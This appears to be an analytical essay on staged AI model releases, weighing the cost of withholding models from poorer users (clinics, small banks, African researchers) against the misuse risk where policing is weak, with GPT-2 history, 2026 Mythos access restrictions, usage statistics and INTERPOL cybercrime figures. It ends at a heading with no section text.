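# Access Equity and Misuse Risk in Staged AI Model Releases

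## Staged release and the two claims it has to weigh

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, with a decision before each one. The steps may follow groups of users (a few vetted companies first, the public later), capabilities (conversation now, help with hacking later or never) or simply dates. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it for models that could help someone do serious harm. The delay gives them time to test the model and other people time to prepare for it. It also leaves some people out at every step, and those who wait longest often have little money and little protection of their own.

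A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs it. At release, the developer decides who may use the model and who may hold the file. It can keep the model for use only inside the company. It can host the model on its own servers and let outsiders send requests through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other firms' software. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", though many come without the training data and code that a fully open release would include.

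The main divide is between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A company that hosts its model can read requests, block some of them and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things and cannot take the weights back.

### From GPT-2 to the gradient of release

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the release. The model's ability to write coherent paragraphs was new, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It therefore published only the smallest of the four versions (124 million parameters) at first. The 355-million version came out in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with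 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the first. Between the first and last releases, four universities studied questions such as how easily GPT-2's text fooled readers and how extremists might use it, while OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people who understood the technology poorly, but no clear case of anyone acting on it.

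It is hard to say what the delay achieved, because the absence of visible misuse is equally consistent with staging having worked and with there never having been much misuse to prevent. Solaiman and colleagues concede that monitoring forums cannot detect a competent state agency. Two groups of students had also replicated the model by then, and one of them published a similar model. OpenAI concluded that motivated people could reproduce GPT-2 whether or not it released the rest.

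*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the episode as an attempt to buy time and asked who should choose the people given early access, a decision OpenAI had made by itself. Outside testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to report unflattering results. The paper proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

Every stage of GPT-2's release put model weights on the internet. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers need not release the weights at all. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled service, so the developer can set limits, watch for misuse and cut users off. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building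 their own copy. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

The argument rests on a model being both information and a tool. Information about how to do something is hard to share only in part. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers, who worried about offensive replies and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who could not replace that code had a useless file, and users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Neither group got a version limited to harmless uses. With a hosted tool, the developer can, at least in principle, allow harmless uses and refuse harmful ones, because it handles each request as it arrives.

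Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside audit and research easier but misuse harder to control. More closed releases concentrate power in a few rich companies, most of them Western, whose systems people use all over the world. Staged release doesn't quite fit as a single level, because it moves a model along the scale over time. GPT-2, for example, began at the second level and ended at the fifth. A leak can cut this process short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

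*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) granted that open release had so far done more good than harm, but predicted that this would stop being true for some models in the near future because AI differs from ordinary software. When a programmer finds a security hole in an open program, the fix is usually simple and spreads to users. With an open-weight model, the fix may be slow and expensive to find, no one can make users install it, and malicious users have every reason not to. They can also remove the safeguards (the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) and train the model in new dangerous skills.

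Seger and colleagues recommended against open-sourcing some models "at least initially" because the risk would be too high. They thought such models might become safe to publish later, as societies grew more resilient and safety methods improved. In the meantime, they wanted developers to look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as staged release and access for researchers. Their case for withholding was therefore about timing, and it gave developers a duty to the people left waiting.

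### What has changed since 2023

Seger and colleagues wrote that existing models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. That claim has since become much harder to maintain in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. It instead gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

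The stages also work differently now. In 2019 OpenAI gave a few research partners early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, but each public release was open to everyone, and the public had to wait for the bigger models. The 2026 stages ration access mainly by customer. One company gets the full model while another gets a restricted version or nothing, which makes fairness a much more pressing question than it was for GPT-2. The intervals between stages are shorter too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from a handful of approved organisations to a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, in less than three months.

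Governments have also intervened in releases. Shevlane allowed that governments might regulate access, and Seger and colleagues asked them to oversee open models, so *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) is a little unfair in saying that their schemes and Solaiman's all describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface. But neither Shevlane nor Seger and colleagues described an intervention like the one in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to it and to its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Fable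 5 came back on 1 July, as The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reported. ComplianceHub's *When Frontier Models Go Private* quotes OpenAI as saying that it, too, limited a preview to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

### The access claim and the misuse claim

Anyone deciding on a restricted release has to weigh two claims. The access claim is that holding a model back denies benefits and protection to the people who have least. The misuse claim is that wide release makes dangerous help available in places where nobody can stop its abuse, and that the victims there are often poor too.

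People who make the access claim argue that early access is an advantage and that developers give it to those who are already strong. Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that when Mythos appeared, some banks without it asked whether JPMorgan Chase, a launch partner, had received an unfair lead, and that senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution that had the model. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of poorer countries, for which the question is who gets time to prepare and who has to manage the consequences afterwards. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that countries relying on American models now know that Washington can withhold them at will, and may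 turn to Chinese ones.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large US firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they found and disclosed, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. This is good evidence that access helps strong defenders, but weaker evidence that exclusion hurts weak ones, since a firm with no security team could not have used the model in the same way. Some of the benefit also reached other companies, because independent researchers, who now had to compete with Mythos in the Glasswing firms' code, found more flaws in those companies' products.

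The misuse claim rests on attackers being able to choose their targets. A criminal group with a capable model has no reason to attack the best-defended bank in New York when easier targets exist. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed for this reason. The problem is worse where police and courts can do little about cybercrime, because a developer's power to close an account may be the only sanction an attacker faces, and publishing the weights removes that power. How much this matters depends on how much a release adds to what criminals can already do (the marginal risk), and the GPT-2 episode showed that early fears can exceed the harm that follows. The IMF also expects containment to be temporary, as capabilities spread and leak.

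A regional bank might want a model to search its own software for flaws. Its systems are old, partly built in-house and partly bought from vendors that also supply hundreds of similar banks. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (May 2026) reported that Mythos was showing the largest US lenders how several minor weaknesses could combine into a serious one, and that they were patching in days what had once taken them weeks. Smaller banks had no direct access and got only what the large ones chose to pass on, so the access claim is true of this bank.

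Suppose the developer, to help the bank, gives everyone the unrestricted model. The bank can then search its software for holes, but a gang can also search the vendor's product, find one hole and use it against every customer the vendor has. *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (Dortch, 2026), written for small American banks, warns that the AI that finds a bank's weak spots may also help criminals find a way in. The bank must test each repair before installing it and may have only a few people to do so. The misuse claim therefore applies to this bank too, and more strongly if the bank is in a country with a weak police force.

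Both claims can apply to the same bank, which can be harmed if it is denied a model or if a criminal gang gets access to it. A developer therefore has to consider whether it can give the bank access without the gang, or at least before it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to argue for giving defenders access first. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to turn a flaw into a weapon, so an equally large improvement in AI speeds up the attacker more. A head start for defenders makes up the difference. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases. The inputs to those simulations came from a forecasting exercise with language models, so the percentages are less reliable than the reasoning about patches.

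### Four grounds of refusal

"No access" can mean quite different things, and our bank might run into any of them.

A refusal based on *capability* withholds a function from the whole public. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the same skill can be used to find a flaw for repair or for attack. When the bank opens an ordinary account and asks for a scan of its payment system, the safeguard blocks the request without taking into account that the bank owns the software.

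A refusal based on *identity* depends on who the applicant is. Anthropic's programme offers three tiers of access to vetted security professionals, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places such schemes between a closed model, whose defensive value is narrow and depends on the vendor's private choices, and a public one, which also makes attacks cheaper. The bank may be honest but unable to prove it, because it lacks the documents or security staff that a vetting team wants to see.

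Refusal by *country* depends on where a customer is, who owns it or what passport its staff hold, and good conduct does not change it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended an existing regional ban to any company more than 50% owned by firms from barred regions such as China, wherever it operates. The stated reason is that governments there can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, which has little to do with whether a given bank would misuse the model. The American order of June 2026 went further and restricted access by nationality, which included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

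Price can also keep people out, even when no one refuses them access. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) and $125 per million of output, which Reuters noted was five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for Glasswing partners and other Mythos customers. By November the latest version, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 and $40, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A small bank must also pay for computing power and people who can act on the results. Publishing a model's weights makes it available, but people may still be unable to afford to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the graphics chips for running one large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, at $200,000 or more.

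The grounds for refusing access need separate treatment because they call for different remedies and because the misuse claim supports them unequally. A subsidy would not help a bank in a barred country, for example, nor would faster vetting help one that cannot afford the tokens. The misuse claim bears directly on capability and identity, but it supports refusal by country only so far as the country predicts misuse. High prices may deter some criminals, but they deter poor defenders at least as effectively, and a successful gang can pay.

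All this suggests an order for the decisions. The first step is to estimate how much exclusion harms the people it leaves out and how much harm it prevents, especially where policing is weak. The record of misuse of models that are already open is the best check on the second estimate. The form of release comes next, because it determines what the developer can still decide afterwards. Once the weights are published, anyone can use the model and the developer cannot withdraw access, whereas with a hosted service the developer must decide whom to admit and on what proof, and later when to widen or withdraw access. Paying for access comes last, because money helps only the people whom the earlier decisions have let in.

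## What delay or refusal costs those left out

When a developer refuses someone a model, that person loses whatever the model would have done for them beyond the best tool they can already get. A rough estimate of the cost multiplies four quantities:

$$C = N \times a \times (v - s) \times T$$

Here *N* is the number of users the developer turns away, and *a* is the share of them who could have used the model if given access. Each would get value *v* from the model in a month and already gets value *s* from the best substitute, and *T* is the length of the delay in months. The difference *v − s* measures the added benefit of the model over the substitute, just as marginal risk measures the added harm.

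An invented example shows how much *a* and *s* matter. Suppose a developer holds a model back for six months from 10,000 clinics, each of which would save 30 hours of staff time a month by using it. If every clinic could use the model and had no alternative, the loss would be 1.8 million hours. If only 4,000 clinics have the power, connection and staff to use any such model, and an older one they can already get saves them 25 hours a month, the loss is 120,000 hours, a fifteenth as much. If those clinics also lose the older model, as they may under a ban on a whole country, the loss rises to 720,000 hours.

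### From available to accessible

*Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, is about the share *a*. It separates availability from accessibility, which debates about open and closed models tend to confuse. A model is *available* when its developer has released it to everyone or to a chosen group. It is *accessible* to a particular person when that person can use it in practice.

Solaiman and colleagues sort the practical obstacles into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing covers hardware, electricity and money. Technical usability covers the software people use to work with a model, from a chat page to retraining tools. Utility is whether the model has the qualities a user needs, such as command of their language or the ability to handle speech as well as text.

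A rural clinic in Uganda might have two nurses, a laptop and a few phones. The nurses might want a model to draft referral letters and translate health leaflets into the local language. Assume they see 50 patients a day on 300 days a year, and that the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each patient. At the prices Solaiman and colleagues collected in early 2025, the year's bill would be as follows.

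| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Clinic's bill for a year | Graphics chips to run it in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | $0.27 / $1.10 | about $16 | $256,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 / $15 | about $200 | weights not published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $5 / $16 | $270 | $200,000 or more |
| GPT-4 | $10 / $30 | $525 | weights not published |

The models and prices are old, but the contrast between the last two columns is what matters to a small user. The clinic could rent Llama for more than 700 years before it had spent what the chips cost. Even Mythos 5.2, at its November price, would cost $540 a year for this workload. That is a lot of money for some clinics, but it is a sum that a ministry or a charity could cover. (A security team that runs a model over millions of lines of code, all day, faces a very different bill.)

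A rented model is useful only when there is power and an internet connection. According to Brookings, the American think tank, 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. The nurses could instead put a small model on the laptop. Solaiman and colleagues note that distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which are smaller models trained to imitate the original, can run on a personal computer. Patient records would also stay in the building. But a distilled model may perform worse, and somebody has to install and maintain it.

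That last problem is technical usability. A nurse can use a chat page without training, but running a model on a laptop takes some skill. Solaiman and colleagues point out that good interfaces also help malicious people with little computer literacy. So an improvement that raises *a* for clinics also raises it for fraudsters.

Utility may be the hardest obstacle for this clinic, because models are less accurate in languages with little online text to learn from. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where such languages dominate, like Malawi and Laos, use AI less than their income and internet access would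 predict. A wider release would not fix this, so the clinic could have an account with every developer and still get a bad leaflet.

### How unequal use is

Microsoft also publishes the broadest count of who uses AI. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period. Microsoft adjusts telemetry (usage data that its own software sends back) for each country's population, internet penetration, and mix of devices and operating systems. In September, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported Microsoft's newest figures, which cover April to June 2026. "Global North" here means the wealthy industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and "Global South" means the developing ones.

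| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft stresses that the gap in AI use between North and South keeps widening. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. Throughout the year, a person in the North was a little under 1.8 times as likely to use AI as a person in the South, and in the latest quarter use grew proportionally slightly faster in the South. This looks more like two groups following the same adoption path from different starting points than like one group dropping off it.

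Countries vary widely around these averages. South Africa's share was 23.1% in the first quarter, 46th of 147 economies, as IT-Online reported. Thailand's was 13.4% in the second quarter, and some of the least developed countries were below 10% in Microsoft's earlier report. The United States, home of the leading closed models, ranked only 21st in the first quarter with 31.3%, less than half the share in the United Arab Emirates. Americans already have permission to use American models, so release decisions cannot be the main factor behind these numbers.

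Internet access alone appears to account for around half of the gap in AI use between North and South, before skills, language or price are considered. Microsoft estimates that 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South are online. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives about 31% for the North and 23% for the South, which reduces the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.3. This calculation is crude, partly because Microsoft uses internet penetration to estimate AI use.

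Anthropic's data show a much steeper divide. Its usage index divides a country's share of the use of Claude, the company's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to population. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a country with 1% higher income per person had a 0.7% higher score, which implies that a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per head. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that use across the world remained uneven and still followed income, although American states were converging fast enough to reach equal use per person in two to five years.

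The two companies measure different things, which is probably why Anthropic's gap is so much larger. Microsoft counts each person as one user, whether they asked a chatbot one question or work with one all day. Anthropic measures how much people use a single product, which many of them pay for. If this explanation is right, poorer countries are further behind in how much people use AI than in how many have tried it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports a similar pattern for companies. About 23% of formal firms in India say they use some form of AI, against 43% in the United States, and the difference is larger for advanced uses.

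These figures put an upper limit on *a*, but they don't directly measure what people lose by being excluded. User counts don't separate people a developer refused from people who have no electricity. Around 84% of working-age people in the Global South do not use generative AI at all, although free versions of popular chatbots are easy to find, so most of them lose little for now when a developer withholds its strongest model.

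The ceiling applies to people who use a model themselves. Many more could benefit when someone else uses it, such as the patients of our clinic or the farmers who rely on an app that one programmer wrote. If a developer refuses that programmer access, *N* should include the farmers.

### What African developers choose

Those programmers have mostly not been waiting for the strongest American models. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Munga (2026) reports that many African developers have turned to open-weight models from Chinese companies. She says they did so because users of a closed model pay for every request and can customise it only as far as the provider allows, whereas they can alter an open-weight model as they like, with no fee per use.

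She also cites the scale of the shift. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, people have published more than 150,000 derivatives (retrained or otherwise altered versions) of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's models come next with 83,000. Both counts are worldwide and measure uploads, not use. They are good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen, but weak evidence about Africa in particular.

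Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a multilingual language model for Uganda, on Qwen 3. For newer work it used Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. According to Munga, Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on a phone, and developers can train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that developers' choice of model has little to do with who is ahead in building the strongest models, and that they would use American models if those suited them better.

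Sunbird's reasons all concern what *Beyond Release* calls resourcing and utility. They fit the hardware figures Brookings reports from a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions. In that survey, 1% had graphics chips on their own premises. Another 4% paid for chips in the cloud, and most of that 4% could afford no more than $1,000 a month. The other 95% worked on ordinary laptops or free cloud tools with tight limits.

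Sunbird's choice shows which of the models within its reach was best for the purpose, not that African developers have no use for stronger ones. To learn what Sunbird would do with a frontier model, somebody would have to offer it one that it could afford and adapt.

### Whether a clinic needs the strongest model

The World Bank makes the best-known case that smaller models are enough. It argues that most developing economies will gain more from adapting existing systems to local languages, data and industries than from building expensive frontier models. Task-specific tools, which it calls "small AI", can already help farmers, teachers and health workers where bandwidth and computing power are short. It reports that Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and that about 900 million people there are offline. Tools that need little computing power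 suit such places even if other tools can do more.

But the World Bank is comparing two options for a government, building a frontier model or adapting an existing one. A clinic in Uganda has to choose between running a small model on its laptop and renting a strong one. The World Bank's argument shows that small models are useful, but not how much better a strong one would be for the same nurse.

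One reason to think the difference could be large is language. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, according to Microsoft. The later GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%, a larger gain in Japanese than in English. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Microsoft thinks better performance in local languages is a main driver of the recent growth of AI use in Asia. It notes that use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, when the release of GPT-5 brought much better Korean.

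Growth that follows a release may have other causes, and Microsoft also credits national policies in Japan. Japanese and Korean are spoken in rich countries and have huge amounts of text, so speakers of a language that hardly appears online may not see the same leap. For such a language, a small model trained on carefully collected local recordings may well outperform a much larger one trained on very little of the language, and Sunbird has bet on this approach.

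A stronger model may also matter more to a clinic that has no doctor. In a city hospital, a specialist reads the model's draft and catches the mistakes, so a mediocre model is good enough. Where nobody can check the draft, each error is more likely to reach a patient, so the same gain in accuracy is worth more. This argument is plausible, but nobody at the clinic can check the stronger model either, and staff who trust it more may question it even less.

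The loss also depends on what a developer withholds. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mainly restricted help with hacking, and the public got much of the rest. A nurse who uses Fable to draft a letter loses very little by not having Mythos. For ordinary services, *v − s* is small when a developer withholds one dangerous skill for a few months. It is much bigger when a developer or a government cuts off a whole country, since a clinic's language support, app and working habits may all depend on the model it loses. Open-weight substitutes reduce the loss, but switching to one takes a software developer's time, and few clinics have a software developer.

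Lower-resource users also depend on strong models indirectly, because the small models they run on laptops are often distilled from stronger ones. If frontier models become harder to distill, these users can end up with worse small models even if they never use a frontier model. The effect is delayed, and nobody is likely to notice it because the better small model was never built.

### Research not done

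An older model is often almost useless as a substitute in research. A nurse can draft a letter with last year's model, but a researcher who wants to know whether a new model gives dangerous answers in Swahili has to test the new model.

Brookings set out this case in early 2025 in an essay on AI safety in Africa. The essay uses "open-access AI" to cover staged releases and API access as well as published weights, so its argument does not depend on open weights. Access lets outside evaluators examine a model and, where the developer allows it, retrain it to behave more safely. It also gives more people a say in what counts as acceptable behaviour. Companies test their models mostly in English, so a model could reveal a dangerous capability in a language that nobody tried. African researchers who work in many of the continent's languages could find such failures.

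If a developer excludes researchers at non-English-speaking institutions from the early stages of a release, those researchers lose work, publications and experience. Everyone else, including the developer, does not learn about the flaws they would have found. Testing by outsiders is one of the main purposes of staged release, so a first stage made up entirely of English-speaking institutions partly defeats that purpose.

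Most of the Brookings essay is about why access alone would not be enough. Developers alone decide what to share and with whom, and one African safety researcher told Brookings that his requests for access were met with scepticism. This is one person's experience, but few people are in a position to have it. Researchers also face the shortages of chips, power and connections described above. In South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic, fewer than 13% of people were online. Travel costs and strict visa rules keep African researchers away from the places where others in the field exchange ideas. Money is short too, since AI safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, and funders in Africa prefer health, farming and education.

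Brookings suggests that African researchers pool their computing power and form networks. They could also ask for a share of development funding by showing how unsafe models would damage the projects it pays for, and become skilled enough at neglected kinds of testing that developers want to give them models. These are sensible steps, but they put most of the work on the people with the fewest resources. Brookings concludes that open access alone cannot secure African countries a meaningful part in governing AI, and it calls for global commitments to share the benefits.

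For research, *v − s* is large, but *N* and *a* are small because few people are waiting and even fewer could start right away. Including them would be cheap, since a few dozen accounts with enough free use to run tests would reach a large part of the group.

### Defence not improved

The value of a defensive tool depends on what the attackers have. Last year's model for finding software flaws becomes less useful once criminals get a better one, because they will find flaws that it misses. For defence, the value of the substitute, *s*, can therefore fall while the defender waits, unlike its value for writing referral letters, which doesn't depend on what anyone else is using. The claim that poorer users need the strongest model is most convincing for defensive uses.

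Direct access would help only some of those left out. Mosk's comparison of the Glasswing firms showed large gains for companies that already had skilled security teams. Our clinic would gain almost nothing from a Mythos account, since neither nurse could act on a list of flaws. It needs the people who maintain its patient-records software to have the model, and it needs the repaired version installed on its laptop. If an AI developer turns those maintainers away, perhaps because they are three volunteers with no company behind them, every clinic that runs the software stays exposed, when one account could have protected thousands of them. A count of rejected applications would miss this harm, and so would Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures, which measure AI use rather than unrepaired flaws.

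A clinic that waits six months for a model that writes better letters loses roughly the same amount each month. A software maintainer who waits six months for a model that is better at finding security flaws may lose nothing for the first five months if no attacker has a comparable model, but lose a great deal in the sixth if someone leaks or publishes the weights of a similar one. The harm to defenders therefore depends on how soon attackers get the same capability and what they do with it.

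## Estimating misuse where policing is weak

A developer can estimate the harm that a release adds in the same rough way as the cost of exclusion, by multiplying four quantities:

$$H = M \times k \times u \times L$$

Here *M* is the number of people who want to use the model for harm, and *k* is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year. The uplift, *u*, is how much the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the loss from each success.

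In an example with invented numbers, 100 fraudsters each send 50 fake invoices a year. A model that polishes the wording adds 0.002 to the chance that a company pays each invoice, and each payment costs the company $5,000. The extra harm is 100 × 50 × 0.002 × $5,000 = $50,000 a year.

If the number of attempts falls from 50 to 25, the extra harm falls to $25,000. That figure is the same whether the police arrest the fraudsters in June or the model's provider closes their accounts in June. But the companies lose more after account closures, because fraudsters without accounts can still send fake invoices. Suppose companies pay one fake invoice in a thousand when fraudsters work without the model and three in a thousand when they use it. The fraudsters then steal $75,000 in a full year with the model. Arrests in June reduce that to $37,500, but account closures reduce it only to $50,000.

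### How police capacity changes the estimate

Enforcement capacity (the ability of police, prosecutors and courts to detect and punish misuse) affects three of the four quantities. Fear of prison lowers *M*, arrests lower *k*, and a bank that freezes a payment in time lowers *L*. If the police in one country prevent 60% of the fraudsters' attempts and recover 40% of the stolen money, the $50,000 of extra harm shrinks to $12,000. If the police in another country prevent 10% and recover 5%, the same model and the same fraudsters cause $42,750 of extra harm, about three and a half times as much.

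A provider that closes accounts quickly enough to halve the remaining attempts saves $6,000 in the first country and about $21,000 in the second, so bans are worth more where policing is weaker.

Bans also work by making misuse tiresome. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat account bans, identity checks and reports to the police as obstacles that lead some people to give up. They propose that a separate team of testers measure how long it takes to get back in after a ban, so that the developer can add that time to its estimate of the effort each offender faces. A report to the police deters much less if the police are unlikely to open a case, so the same safeguards may deter fewer people in a country with weak policing.

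The simple formula assumes that the model changes only the chance of success, which is a serious limitation. A model that writes invoices in seconds will also lead fraudsters to send more of them. If each fraudster in our example now sends 100 a year, they steal $150,000 instead of the $25,000 they would have stolen without the model. The extra harm is $125,000, two and a half times the first estimate.

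In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack with and without AI. They let AI change four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. In one example, 10 attackers make 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, for an expected total of about $102 million a year. They modelled nine types of attack and found that the AI systems of 2025, much weaker than today's, increased the expected damage in seven. No single factor accounted for most of the increase.

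Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the nine models. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This makes misuse harder to estimate in a country with weak police, because policing affects the first three factors. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

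### What INTERPOL's African figures measure

For its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), INTERPOL surveyed 49 member countries and received replies from police agencies, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities in 36 of them. (OCCRP's news report *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) incorrectly gives the number of responding countries as 26.) The response rate was 94% in West Africa but only 56% in East Africa. INTERPOL compared the answers with data from private security companies.

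The survey almost certainly found that 20 of 36 countries see AI in their cybercrime cases at least occasionally. It doesn't support the claim INTERPOL (2026) made when announcing the results in August, that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The 55% is the sum of 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently", and a single crime cannot involve AI occasionally. Those words make sense as answers to a question about how often the police see AI in their cases. The percentages also fit the number of replies, since 17 of 36 countries is 47% and 3 of 36 is 8%. A country could answer "occasionally" if AI played a part in one case in fifty.

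Linking a crime to AI in this sense doesn't establish uplift, because the fraud might have worked just as well without the model. The model might also have been a commercial chatbot, an open-weight model or a deepfake app. The police may miss AI when criminals use it, or suspect it when they don't. According to INTERPOL, only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 8% of intelligence analysts have advanced expertise in AI.

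The loss figure has a similar problem. INTERPOL reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, citing Microsoft, whose *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) credits the World Economic Forum. The last source in this chain, the Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025), gives the same numbers as the losses connected with two police operations that INTERPOL helped to run, Serengeti in 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025. INTERPOL's announcement of the first operation, *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024), described the $193 million as losses "worldwide".

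So the doubling shows that the police worked on bigger cases in 2025. The increase came from one case. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) describes a cryptocurrency investment fraud in Zambia with 65,000 victims and losses of about $300 million. Without that case, the 2025 totals are about $185 million in losses and 23,000 victims, both lower than the year before.

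| | Serengeti (2024) | Serengeti 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 35,224 | 87,858 |
| Losses | $193.0 million | $485.0 million |
| Average loss per victim | about $5,480 | about $5,520 |
| Money recovered | $44.0 million (23%) | $97.4 million (20%) |

The operations are a better source for *L* than for the total. The average loss was almost the same in both years and close to the $5,000 in the invented example. The police recovered about a fifth of the money in these cases, where investigators from many countries worked together. They probably recover much less in an ordinary case.

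INTERPOL also estimates at least $5 billion in direct damage across Africa in 2025, ten times the headline figure. Nobody knows which is closer to the true total, because most victims never report the crime and countries count losses differently.

Dollar totals also understate the harm to the poorest victims. INTERPOL reports that criminals in Kenya used more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards to take over phone numbers and steal about $3.8 million from mobile wallets, or roughly $31 a card. The average Serengeti loss was about 180 times larger, but $31 may be a market trader's savings for the month.

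The figures on police capacity are more informative because agencies know their own staff and equipment, though an agency seeking a bigger budget has a reason to stress its shortages. In the 2026 survey, 94% reported too few digital forensics tools and 78% reported inadequate budgets and specialist staff. Only 17% of countries had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. INTERPOL (2025) found in the previous edition that 90% of African countries needed "significant improvement" in law enforcement or prosecution capacity and that only 30% had an incident reporting system.

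The formula needs the share of attempts that the police stop, and none of these figures measures it. They do make a low share more believable, and help explain it. In the 2026 survey, 89% of respondents named cross-border cooperation as the most serious obstacle to successful investigations. Police in Nairobi, for example, won't gain much from more forensic equipment if the offender is in Phnom Penh.

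### Where offenders sit and who can stop them

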